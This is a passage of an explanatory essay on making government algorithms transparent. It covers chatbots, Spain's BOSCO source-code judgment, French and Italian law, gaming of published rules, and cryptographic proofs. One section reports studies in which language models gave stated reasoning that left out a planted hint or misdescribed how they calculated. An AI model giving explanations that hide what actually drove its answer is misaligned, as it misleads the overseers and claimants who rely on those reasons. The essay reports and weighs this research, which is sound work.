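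For the last three types, publishing the parameters would tell the public very little. A language model has billions of them, and none corresponds to a factor such as "changed address". Researchers could usefully run and test a published model, but they could not tell from its parameters why it produced a given output. New York's chatbot shows why such testing matters. The city had not tested it enough on local law, and the chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

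### What governments can publish about language models and agents

An agency can still publish a language model's name and exact version, the instructions it gives the model, the tools the model can use, evaluation results, a log of changes and records of what the model has done.

The exact version of a model matters because a supplier's next model may answer the same question differently. Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) has published a transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, for the chatbot of that name, which answers questions using the government's web pages. The record identifies the version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that writes the answers and the Amazon model that helps to find relevant pages. It also describes how these parts work together, how the team tests the answers and how the system rejects questions that contain personal data. But it gives no accuracy scores,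 and the test questions are not public.

The record is also out of date. The department published it on 7 October 2025, and it lists no later update. It describes a four-week trial with at most 2,000 users, who would then lose access. But in May 2026 the government opened the chatbot to users of its app, as Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced. Readers of the record cannot tell whether the chatbot still uses the same model.

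The team has been more open on its blogs. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the system has changed since the first prototype in July 2023. To get a full picture, readers have to find these posts and work out which version each one covers.

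Instructions, or prompts, are the part of a language model's logic that ordinary people can most easily read. When the British team decided to publish its chatbot's code in January 2025, it kept the prompts private by moving them and some settings into a closed part of the project. Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that publishing the prompts would give attackers a significant advantage, and that the prompts contain inflammatory language as examples of what the chatbot must not say. The team also lost part of the project's version history by removing earlier references to this material.

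Published prompts can expose flaws in a system's instructions, as an American case shows. In 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer in the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He later put the prompts online, and ProPublica asked experts to examine them. They found that the prompts instructed the model to spare contracts for "direct patient care" and to target those that staff could easily take over, without giving it the knowledge to recognise either. The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said he knew others would check the list before anyone cancelled a contract.

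The prompts explain many of these errors, but nobody could have predicted all of them from the prompts alone. The model flagged many audit and compliance contracts despite instructions that should have protected them. Unlike a conventional program, which runs its code as written, a language model may follow an instruction in one case and not in the next. Evaluation results should therefore be published with the prompts.

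Canada has published such results for AI Answers, a system that answers questions about federal services. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) names the model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) and the ten institutions it wrote separate prompts for. It reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three successive trials, with nearly equal figures for English and French. It also discloses weaknesses, such as more errors in answers to follow-up questions and links that lead to a general page instead of the right one.

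Publishing this much detail lets outsiders question the figures. The office reports that experts evaluated 800 questions from the first trial, which would be 45% of the total, but elsewhere it puts the share at 13%. In the third trial, an AI system did 174 of the 1,155 evaluations behind the accuracy figure. An auditor would want to ask about both points, though neither means that the accuracy figures are wrong.

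AI Answers also shows why agencies should log changes to prompts. When the government announced its budget on 4 November 2025, the team added a prompt for the finance department within the hour. The team reports that the answers about the budget were accurate. But someone who received a wrong answer that morning could not reproduce it in the afternoon without knowing what had changed. The list of "latest changes" at the end of the office's page covers edits to the page, not to the system.

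An agent's tools and permissions are the most important items on the list for judging how much harm it could do. If Anna's agency gives its agent no way to issue a decision, the agent cannot refuse her, whatever its instructions. According to the British record, GOV.UK Chat makes no decisions and takes no actions for users. For systems that do act, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises departments to consider agents only when the "decision boundaries are explicit" and somebody is clearly accountable. A department that follows this advice already has a list of what its agent may do and could easily publish it.

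Records of actions show what an agent did in a particular case. For Anna's claim, the log might show that the agent opened the tax register, found a payment of €9,000, classified it as regular income and drafted a refusal. The severance-pay error would be visible in the third step. Such logs contain personal data, so an agency can hardly publish them in full. It could show Anna her own log and publish totals for the rest. The British team stores questions, answers and the model's intermediate responses for 12 months, and gives members of its own AI team access to them.

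### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A log shows that the agent classified the payment as regular income, but not why. Officials can ask the agent for an explanation, which language models readily produce. Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An agency might be tempted to publish either text, or put it in the letter to the claimant, as the reason for the decision.

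Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a model's chain of thought is not enough to explain its answer. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must really depend on the steps, the text must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound.

Models often fail these tests. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers put a suggested answer in the question. The models usually chose that answer and then wrote a justification that did not mention the suggestion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study, researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation. When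 they asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

In a plainer example, from the contract reviews at Veterans Affairs, the model marked every field for one contract "not found" but still recommended cancellation. The stated reason was that nothing showed the contract involved direct patient care, but the contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

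Stated reasoning can be faithful to how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that tests with planted hints can overstate how unfaithful it is, and the models in these experiments are no longer the newest. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews research finding that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that models often go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on one. An agent's account of a twelve-step benefit calculation may therefore deserve more trust than its account of why a claim looked suspicious.

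Supervisors can test whether a stated reason was a cause. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that what matters in the question should reach the answer through the written reasoning, so changing the reasoning should change the answer. An agency can run a similar test by changing the facts. Suppose the agent tells Anna in a letter that it refused her claim because her income was too high, but her file also contains a caseworker's note that she was rude on the telephone. A supervisor can delete the note and run the claim again, preferably many times because the output may vary. If most of the refusals turn into approvals, the note was a cause, although the letter omitted it. Anna or a journalist could not run this test with the letter alone, because they would need access to the system or a supervisor who has it.

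The letter is still useful to her. If it says severance pay counts as regular income, she can show that this is legally wrong, whatever led the agent to write it.

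## The case for publishing the logic, and the Spanish source-code judgment

If a letter gives a reason for refusing Anna's claim, she can contest that refusal. Advocates of publishing the logic itself want anyone to be able to check the rule behind all the refusals. They start from the old legal idea that a state may hold people only to rules they can read.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller counted publication of the laws among the conditions a legal system must meet to exist. He accepted that hardly anyone reads statutes, but thought publishing them was still worthwhile because other people copy the few who know the law, and because nobody can criticise a rule they have not seen.

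### When the program takes the place of the act

The act sets the rule on Anna's benefit, but in practice what she receives depends on how the program treats her severance pay. Where the program departs from the act, its result stands unless someone appeals. On this argument, the public should be able to read a program that applies the law to everyone, just as it can read the law.

One objection to publishing a program's logic is that officials have always applied the law through interpretations they never published. A caseworker's interpretation of "regular income" was in her head, and no one had a right to inspect it. But claimants could ask her to explain it, and a colleague might have read the term differently, which would have shown that its meaning was open to dispute. A program applies the same interpretation to everyone, so its mistakes produce no such disagreements. Its interpretation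 is also already written down, so the agency can publish it with little effort.

Governments also reply that people can compare their own circumstances with the published act. That helps someone who knows which condition she supposedly failed and is willing to appeal, but not people who assume the computer is right.

Although most people cannot read code, Fuller's point about statutes still applies, because one programmer who finds an error can help everyone it affects.

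The argument for publication is strongest where no independent body checks the agency. If the rules are also secret, the people who wrote them may be the only ones who can read them. Publication can only partly make up for the lack of a supervisor, because a reader who finds an error cannot order anyone to fix it.

### A green flag or a red one

Spain's most important case on this question is about the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. The discount is normally 35% for "vulnerable" consumers and 50% for the poorest, but the government has raised it to 42.5% and 57.5% until the end of 2026, according to the ecological transition ministry's *Preguntas frecuentes*. Most recipients qualify because their household income is low. The income limit depends on household size and is higher if, for example, a member is disabled or has suffered gender-based violence.

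People apply to their electricity company, which enters their details in BOSCO, a program the ministry put into service in November 2017. BOSCO checks the details against government databases and reports to the company whether the applicant meets the conditions, without showing it the applicant's tax records. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judgment that settled the dispute, describes the result as a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. BOSCO gives a reason if it cannot carry out the check, but not if it finds that the applicant does not qualify.

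Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, had worked with Spain's competition regulator on an app to help people apply. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Fighting for Algorithmic Transparency in Spain*, Civio then received dozens of calls from people the program had wrongly turned down. Some had learned from Civio's app that they were eligible. The app was in effect a second program based on the same regulations, so each difference between their results suggested that one of them was wrong.

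Nobody has published a reliable count of wrong refusals. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, and cites the complicated procedure and the lack of information as causes, as well as the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports more than half a million rejected applications but attributes only some of them to BOSCO. It adds that many people may never have applied, because of the paperwork or because they had not heard of the discount.

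### Two documents and two defeats

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, the source code then in use and anything else explaining how it worked. The ministry did not answer, so Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the body that reviews refusals of access to information. The ministry then argued that releasing the material would endanger national security and personal data, that source code was not "public information", and that others could use it to copy the program.

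In February 2019 the council rejected the security argument because the ministry had given hardly any reasons for it. But it held that copyright protected the code, and ordered the ministry to hand over everything else.

Civio received a "functional analysis", which described what the program does and how, and a set of "test cases", which described typical applicants and how the program would respond to each. Civio could see from these documents that BOSCO was turning down eligible people, according to the Digital Freedom Fund. Civio later named two errors in court. BOSCO refused the discount to widows, an error much like the one in the invented heating program, and it required large families to give a consent that the regulations did not mention.

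Complaints and a description in ordinary language had been enough to expose a serious fault, which complicates the case for publishing source code. Civio replied that it needed the code to find out whether there were other faults. Nobody could tell from the documents whether the programmers had followed them.

A Madrid court rejected Civio's claim in December 2021. It reasoned that an administrative body makes the decision, using BOSCO as a tool, and that anyone who disagrees can challenge the result. It found that the two documents showed how the system worked and that it worked correctly, so it saw no basis for the alleged errors. It also said that when BOSCO lacks the data for a check, the applicant has not been refused and only has to send in documents. But the ministerial order, as the Tribunal Supremo later quoted it, requires the electricity company to reject the application in that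 situation.

The National High Court upheld the decision in April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay the costs. Both courts relied on a security report by a deputy director general at the industry ministry, whose IT unit ran BOSCO for the ecological transition ministry. He warned that attackers could search the code for a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw that its makers do not know about and so have not fixed. They might then reach records of people's incomes and disabilities, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or impersonate the ministry in scams. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state cybersecurity body, added that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe.

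The most detailed evidence against letting outsiders check the system was a report by the unit that operated it. That unit knew the system best. Civio was able to question the report in court and, as the High Court pointed out, could also have brought its own expert. But an operator has reasons to overstate the danger of disclosure, and the High Court treated the report as conclusive without weighing that danger against the public's interest in seeing the code.

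### The code is not the law

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Transparency Council had changed its view of requests for algorithms and no longer defended its decision. The court heard the case on 8 July 2025 and ruled for Civio on 11 September.

Civio had made a literal version of the democratic argument in court. Spanish copyright does not protect laws, regulations or official acts. Civio argued that this exclusion covered BOSCO because the program translates the regulations into computer language and so becomes the real regulation for each applicant.

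The court disagreed. It held that BOSCO is a computer program that checks conditions the law has already set, and that copyright protects its code like any other program's. Civio had accepted at the hearing that copyright applied.

On the court's view, the regulations are the only law, so a program that departs from them is wrong. This may be better for applicants, because if the code were itself a legal rule, the ministry could defend refusing a widow's application by arguing that the program had applied the rule in force.

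### Copyright and security on the scales

Under Spain's transparency act, an authority can withhold information to protect copyright or public security, among other interests. The act requires any such limit to be justified and proportionate, taking into account whether a greater interest favours access. The Tribunal Supremo therefore went beyond finding that the limits applied and asked how much harm disclosure would do and what the public would gain.

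The court gave little weight to copyright, which exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. The state had written BOSCO itself because the law required it, and was not trying to sell it. Civio had warned that copyright protects almost every document an authority produces, so an absolute exception would leave very little public. The court thought the authority could reduce the risk of misuse by forbidding Civio to pass on the code or requiring confidentiality.

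The security argument was harder to answer because the Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so it had to accept that disclosure makes vulnerabilities more serious. But the Cryptologic Centre had said this of *any* program, and the court counted that against the state. It reasoned that if a risk common to all programs were enough to refuse disclosure, no one could ever obtain any program's source code, and the act does not give security such absolute priority.

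The court added that authorities can foresee most of these risks and design their programs to withstand them. The code contains no applicants' data, and the danger was confined to one narrow program that the state's own lawyers called auxiliary. Outside readers might also find weaknesses early enough for the ministry to fix them. The court cited Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, as a sensitive public program whose code the government had published.

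The judges decided that the state had not described the risks of releasing BOSCO's code well enough to outweigh the reasons for access. They did not find that release would be safe, and they had no expert evidence that it would be. They admitted that the security benefits of openness were as hypothetical as the dangers. A ministry that could identify a specific weakness and explain why it could not repair that weakness would have a better case.

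The court weighed the objections to disclosure against BOSCO's effects on applicants. The system decides who gets help with energy bills, and the people it refuses are often poor. They have difficulty contesting a refusal because BOSCO gives no reasons, and any error repeats across all similar cases. The court also cited a 2024 decision in which Spain's data protection agency had classified BOSCO as an automated decision-maker, which undercut the lower courts' description of it as a mere tool.

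The court considered the ministry's functional explanation insufficient because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program's instructions match the regulations.

### The missing supervisor

The court also wrote that its arguments carry special weight in a regulatory setting where no independent supervisory authorities exist ("donde no existen autoridades de supervisión independientes") to guarantee that such programs work properly. Apart from going to court, people then depend on access to the algorithm or the code to check how it affects them.

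The remark is part of the court's reasoning, and the court did not make access conditional on the absence of a supervisor. But a future government could set up an inspectorate and cite the remark to argue that the public no longer needs the code. The strength of that argument would depend on what the inspectorate could do. The data protection agency, for example, is independent and had examined BOSCO, but checking the discount rules is not its job.

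Spain has also had an agency for supervising AI since 2023. It belongs to a ministry, and its main task is to enforce the EU's AI Act, which largely excludes rule-based programs. The gap the court described will probably remain for programs like BOSCO, even as supervision of learned models improves.

### What the ruling covers and what happened next

The court declared that automated decisions, especially about social rights, call for transparency, and that this may "en ocasiones" (sometimes) require access to source code. *El impacto del Caso Bosco* (Wisner Glusko, 2025) likewise ties the ruling to the recognition of social rights and the protection of vulnerable people. Civio described the ruling more broadly, announcing that it "now applies to any, any algorithm or programme" that authorities use and that affects citizens. But an authority that receives the next request can still argue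 that its program is less important than BOSCO or more dangerous to disclose.

It could also try to argue that the person asking is not in the same position as Civio. Anyone can request information in Spain without giving a reason. But the court gave some weight to Civio's role as a watchdog, following a 2016 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights recognised a right of access for those who scrutinise government on the public's behalf. Someone like Anna could make the same request, though she might find it harder to show a public interest.

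The court ordered the ministry to give Civio access to the code, but did not order it to publish anything. The court's suggestions about confidentiality leave open whether Civio may show the code to others. If the ministry imposed a duty of confidentiality, the arrangement would be closer to an outside audit than to publishing a law, because Civio could check BOSCO and report its conclusions but nobody else could check Civio's work.

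The ministry had not handed over the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, which lists enforcing the judgment as a goal for 2026. It is unclear whether the ministry has done so since. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) described Civio's plans in August but did not mention a delivery. No findings from the code have become public, so after eight years the only known errors are those Civio found without it.

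The delay may also have made the code less useful. Civio asked in 2018 for the version then in use, but the judgment does not specify a version. Civio could learn little about earlier refusals from today's code without the version history.

Such delays are common in Spain. Civio counted 324 decisions in favour of access that central government bodies had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level. An authority that expects no penalty can withhold information for years after losing a case.

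The ruling has begun to affect how authorities discuss new requests. In *Informe6 2025* (2025), Madrid's city council calls it especially relevant to requests for source code. Vink reports that Civio was preparing to use the judgment in requests for algorithms in social security and the public employment services. Civio planned to record the arguments agencies use to resist and to challenge two or three refusals in court. The results of those requests will show whether the judgment has changed the practice of agencies beyond the one program in dispute.

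### France makes secrecy cost something

A 2016 French law, the *loi pour une République numérique*, requires all but the smallest authorities to publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals, without the need for a lawsuit about each program. Authorities must state in each decision that an algorithm played a part. The person concerned can then ask how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to the case.

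The same law lists source code among the administrative documents that people can request. France's commission on access to documents had already taken that view in 2015, in a dispute over the program that calculates income tax, and the tax administration released the code in 2016. If Civio had made its request in France, it would not have had to spend years arguing over whether a program counts as public information, though it could still have faced exceptions for security and other secrets.

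In 2018 the French parliament allowed authorities to leave more decisions entirely to algorithms. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws against the constitution, upheld this that June, partly because the law set conditions. If an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. People must be able to appeal, and the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone to decide the appeal. Since July 2020 a fully automated decision has also been void if it does not mention the algorithm.

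Under this rule, an authority can keep a program's logic secret or let the program decide by itself, but not both. The Spanish ministry never had to make that choice. The rule has a weak point, since an authority can keep the logic secret and still get most of the savings by having an official approve the program's proposals with a click.

The council also held that the authority must master the algorithm and its changes, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and in intelligible terms, how it handled their case. It concluded that the authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Finland's law is stricter because it requires a person to have drawn up the rules in advance. A learned model that stays fixed after training might satisfy the French rule if officials could explain its results.

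### Parcoursup and the limits of the French rules

A major exception to the French duty to publish applied to universities. Since 2018, school leavers have applied for higher education through a national platform, Parcoursup. The ministry published the code that matches applicants to places, but many universities first ranked applicants using their own calculations. These "local algorithms" could matter more to an applicant than the national one.

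Parliament had exempted them from the general rules to protect the secrecy of the admission committees' deliberations. Applicants could ask for the criteria and reasons in their own cases, but only after the decision. When a students' union, UNEF, asked a university in the French Caribbean for its algorithm, a local court ordered the university to hand it over. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned that order in 2019 because the law gave such information only to applicants.

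UNEF then challenged the exemption itself. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council recognised for the first time that the constitution protects access to administrative documents. It based this right on the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which entitles society to ask every public official for an account of his administration. The council held that keeping deliberations secret was a legitimate aim, but that it could not justify denying access to everyone except the applicants once admissions were over. Each institution must therefore publish the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms.

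UNEF won a constitutional principle but did not get access to the algorithms. If a university publishes only that it considered mathematics grades and a motivation letter, nobody can work out how much a better grade would have helped. The information also comes too late for that year's applicants, though applicants the following year can use it. The council accepted these limits partly because the law did not allow the committees to leave their decisions to an algorithm alone.

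### Italy's teachers and the rule in mathematical form

In 2016 an algorithm assigned thousands of Italian teachers to posts as part of a school reform. It sent some of them hundreds of kilometres from home, while colleagues who ranked below them got the posts they had wanted. The education ministry gave a teachers' union a description of the algorithm but refused to release its source code. In 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to hand over the code, reasoning that a reader learns less from a description in Italian than from the program itself. The Spanish court reasoned in much the same way about BOSCO in 2025.

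The disputes over the postings reached the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In April 2019 it ruled for teachers who could not find out why the algorithm had placed them where it did. It held that an algorithmic rule is a full legal and administrative rule, even in mathematical form. The court said people must be able to learn who made the rule and how, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it follows and which data it uses. The authority must also explain the technical formula in terms of the legal rule behind it, and judges must be able to review the entire algorithmic rule.

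In December 2019 the same court added that a company supplying such a program cannot rely on trade secrecy. The court reasoned that a company accepts the necessary transparency when it supplies software for the exercise of public power. It also required that a person be able to check and correct the algorithm's decision, and that the algorithm not discriminate. The question of a supplier's trade secrecy did not arise with BOSCO because the state owned the program, and the Tribunal Supremo treated public ownership as a reason to give copyright less weight. A Spanish agency using a vendor's program could therefore resist disclosure more easily than an Italian one.

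| | Spain | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main source of the duty** | The Supreme Court's reading of the transparency act | A 2016 law and decisions of the Constitutional Council | Rulings of the Council of State |
| **How the law sees the program** | As a copyrighted tool that applies legal rules | As an administrative document, with rules the authority must publish | As an administrative rule in mathematical form |
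| **What people can see** | The code, if the interest in access outweighs the harm | The main rules, plus the weights applied to their own case on request | The algorithm's authors, method, priorities and data |
| **What secrecy costs the authority** | Possibly a lawsuit | The right to let the program decide alone | The risk that a court annuls its decisions |

Openness is the default under the Italian approach. In Spain, someone has to request each program, and the authority can argue each time that this one is different. The Italian court also gave the teachers a remedy, because it treated the ministry's failure to explain the algorithm as a defect in the postings. Civio won a right to see the code, but its win did not reopen any refused applications.

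Outside engineers examined the disputed Italian code for the union in 2017. They criticised it as convoluted and outdated, and found that part of it was written in COBOL, a language from 1959. Their report gave the teachers something specific to argue about, but by then many teachers had already spent a school year in the wrong province.

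## The case for limited disclosure

The programs in the Spanish and Italian cases were supposed to apply published law, so their source code would hardly have helped anyone cheat. The case against full publication is strongest for systems that choose which tax returns to audit or which benefit claims to check for fraud, because people could use the published logic to avoid being caught. Opponents also argue that publication helps hackers, reveals vendors' trade secrets and exposes personal data, and that most people can't read the code.

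Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, gave the best-known version of this case in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016). One of them, Edward Felten, was later among the dismissed members of the US privacy board. They argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold an agency to account. They propose that an agency should prove that it followed its rule, even if it cannot disclose the rule.

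### People adapt to published rules

Tax authorities look for entries on a return that often accompany evasion. Kroll and colleagues point out that if the authorities published a list of these entries, tax cheats would change them, and the entries would no longer help detect evasion.

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models people who learn the decision rule and can then change their features at a cost. Someone with features *x* changes them to *x*′ if the gain from a better decision is greater than the cost, *c*(*x*, *x*′).

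Suppose an agency pays a €100 bonus to job seekers who have at least 50 points for training courses, and a false certificate costs €40 per point. Faking two points costs less than the bonus and faking three costs more, so people with 48 or 49 points will cheat. The agency can anticipate this and raise the bar to 52, which makes cheating unprofitable for someone with 49 points. Now only people who really have 50 points or more get the bonus, but those with 50 or 51 have to buy false certificates to get money they deserve, and lose it if they are too honest to do so. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), which has an example with the same thresholds, calls this extra effort the "cost of strategy". *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proposes measuring it as the average cost to people who ought to get a positive decision, because a designer who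 looks only at accuracy will not notice it.

The main reply is that the law is often meant to make people adapt. An employer who buys accident insurance to avoid the Finnish State Treasury's fee has obeyed the law, while one who hides the workers has evaded it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives the example of job applicants who learn what an employer's software rewards. Some polish their résumés, and others contribute more to open-source projects, which may make them better programmers. It matters whether the change affects what the agency cares about or only how it is measured. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) describes a line of research on people who respond to a rule by really changing.

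Some factors are also easier to fake than others. Kroll and colleagues expect people to game weak stand-ins that they can easily change more than factors that are hard to change or close to what the agency wants to know. Anna cannot alter her age or the wages her employer reports to the tax register, so the agency loses little by publishing that these count. She could more easily misreport who lives with her or what she owns, if nobody checks.

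In Colombia, a poverty score called Sisbén determines eligibility for social benefits, including health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp break appeared in the scores exactly at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the scoring formula. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. An earlier version of the study, with the same title, reports that some households' scores had been lowered to make them look poorer.

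The fraud shows that a known formula can be gamed on a large scale, but it happened after the government gave the formula to local officials, who need it, or can get it, even when the public can't. Keeping the formula secret from the public would not have prevented the fraud. Researchers detected it from the pattern of scores, which is an argument for publishing that pattern.

Indonesia's government counts households' possessions to decide who is poor. In *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues report an experiment in which the census of 25 million households included questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards in some randomly chosen provinces. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the difference then faded. Television sales did not change, so people seem to have hidden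 a few televisions for a while rather than bought fewer. SIM card ownership did not change either.

The Indonesian households could guess from the questions which possessions mattered, but they could not learn the weights or the threshold that way. The Colombian officials had the whole formula and could influence the records. Together, the studies support publishing the factors and being more careful with exact weights and thresholds, especially if the people who enter the data have something to gain. An agency can also check some claims at random. Kroll and colleagues note that random audits leave tax evaders with a risk they can reduce but not remove, even if they know the rest of the rule.

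### AI tools that find security flaws

When the Spanish ministry argued that attackers could search BOSCO's code for flaws, AI could not yet do much of the searching. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. According to Neowin's *Is this the end?*, one had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system famous for its security. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

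NHS England, which runs the English health service, then told its staff to make its public code private by 11 May. The order affected several hundred code collections, according to *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026). Willison (2026) writes in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* that the NHS was responding to flaws reported to it through Glasswing.

Three days after the deadline, the British government published guidance that recommends nearly the opposite. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* tells departments to keep code open by default. It accepts that source code lets attackers search for flaws faster and that AI may increase that advantage. If attackers can find and use a flaw within days, an agency that takes two months to repair it is in more danger than it used to be. But publication does not create the flaw, attackers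 can also probe the running service, and the agency can use the same AI tools to find the flaw first. Making code private after years of publication may achieve little, because other people already have copies.

The blogger Terence Eden goes further in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026), arguing that AI tools are as effective against closed software as against open software. His claim is most plausible for programs that people install, because an attacker can take the installed copy apart. A program like BOSCO runs on the ministry's own computers, so outsiders can only send it requests and look at the answers, and keeping its code secret probably does hide some information from them.

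Whether to limit disclosure should depend in each case on how much would be hidden. Under the British guidance, a department that wants to keep code closed must write down who the attacker is, what extra help publication would give them, and how this could realistically lead to harm. The exception must be narrow, and it expires unless someone approves it again. Kimmich and John complain that NHS England published no such analysis.

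Agencies do not have to publish everything in a program. The guidance assumes that they leave out passwords, internal network addresses and security thresholds. If programmers keep the benefit rules in separate files from the code that handles logins and databases, the agency can publish the rules and give attackers very little help.

### Trade secrets and a €10 phone contract

A vendor that spends millions on a fraud model may lose that investment if disclosure lets competitors copy the model. It may then charge governments more or stop selling to them. Italy's Council of State rejected this argument, holding that a company that supplies software for public decisions accepts the necessary transparency. Agencies can also settle disclosure terms before they buy, when the vendor still wants the contract.

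A harder problem is that a vendor can call almost anything a trade secret, and the person who wants to see it can't tell whether the claim is true. The CJEU dealt with this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It claimed the rest was a trade secret.

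An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already done its duty. The customer sued again. The next court appointed an expert, who thought the customer needed the formula, the value it had assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers to check whether the explanation was true.

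The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The system's complexity is no excuse for not giving one. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

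If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

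The GDPR also applies to public authorities, so Anna could use this right if a computer alone had refused her claim. Her agency might answer that a caseworker made the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU treated a score as an automated decision if someone else relied heavily on it. That ruling would help Anna if the caseworker confirms nearly everything the computer recommends.

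The ruling gives the public nothing directly, since the explanation goes to one person. But if the agency tells each claimant which change would have altered the result, a few dozen claimants who compare their letters can work out much of the formula. An agency that explains its decisions properly therefore cannot expect to keep its formula completely secret for long.

### Personal data inside the model

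A learned model can retain information about people in its training data. Suppose a fraud model contains a branch for households with six children in one village, and only one family fits. Anyone who reads the model can infer what inspectors found when they visited that family. A language model trained on case files might repeat names and diagnoses from them.

Protecting the privacy of people in case files is no reason to withhold a rule-based program, because its rules do not come from those files. It is also a weak reason to withhold a simple formula. The French family benefits fund used 12,000 files to fit its risk score, and the published odds ratios reveal practically nothing about any one household.

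For larger models, a developer can use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the result and adds random noise to hide the effect that remains. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that can prove to outsiders that a developer used this method, for models with up to 11 million parameters. The noise reduces accuracy somewhat, usually most for small groups. An agency that does not want to accept that loss has a fair argument for showing the parameters only to an auditor.

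### Most people cannot read code

Non-experts cannot read source code, and Kroll and colleagues add that even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. The code used to train a machine-learning model is even less informative, because it shows how the model learned but not what it learned.

The objection is weaker now than it was in 2016. As with Fuller's statutes, one capable reader is enough, and such readers are becoming easier to find. An AI tool that can search a program for security flaws can presumably also compare the program with an act of parliament, so a widows' association may no longer need to know a programmer.

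But Kroll and colleagues also argue that even someone who understands the published code perfectly can't tell from it whether the agency used it in her case. Their example is the lottery through which the US State Department awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government picks people it likes, and winners may face reprisals at home because others think they must have worked for the Americans. Publishing the code would not settle these suspicions, because the program draws new random numbers each time and anyone who ran it again would get different winners. Publishing the list of applicants would violate their privacy.

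Code can also change after an agency has published it, and some learned models change with every new case, so Kroll and colleagues call publication insufficient. They also call it unnecessary, because cryptography can let people check that an agency followed its rule even if they cannot see the rule.

### Proving that a decision followed a secret rule

If Anna's agency wants to keep the weights and threshold of its fraud model secret, it could start with a cryptographic commitment to them, which works like a sealed envelope that anyone can see but nobody can open or alter.

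1. Before using the model, the agency puts the complete rule in a file and adds a long random number, the key. A public formula turns the two into a short string of characters. This is commitment A, and the agency prints it in the official gazette. If anyone later changed the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31, the string would no longer match.
2. When the model scores Anna's claim, the agency makes commitment B to her data and commitment C to the result. It gives her the keys to both, so she can check that B contains her correct address.
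3. The agency's computer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the result in C.
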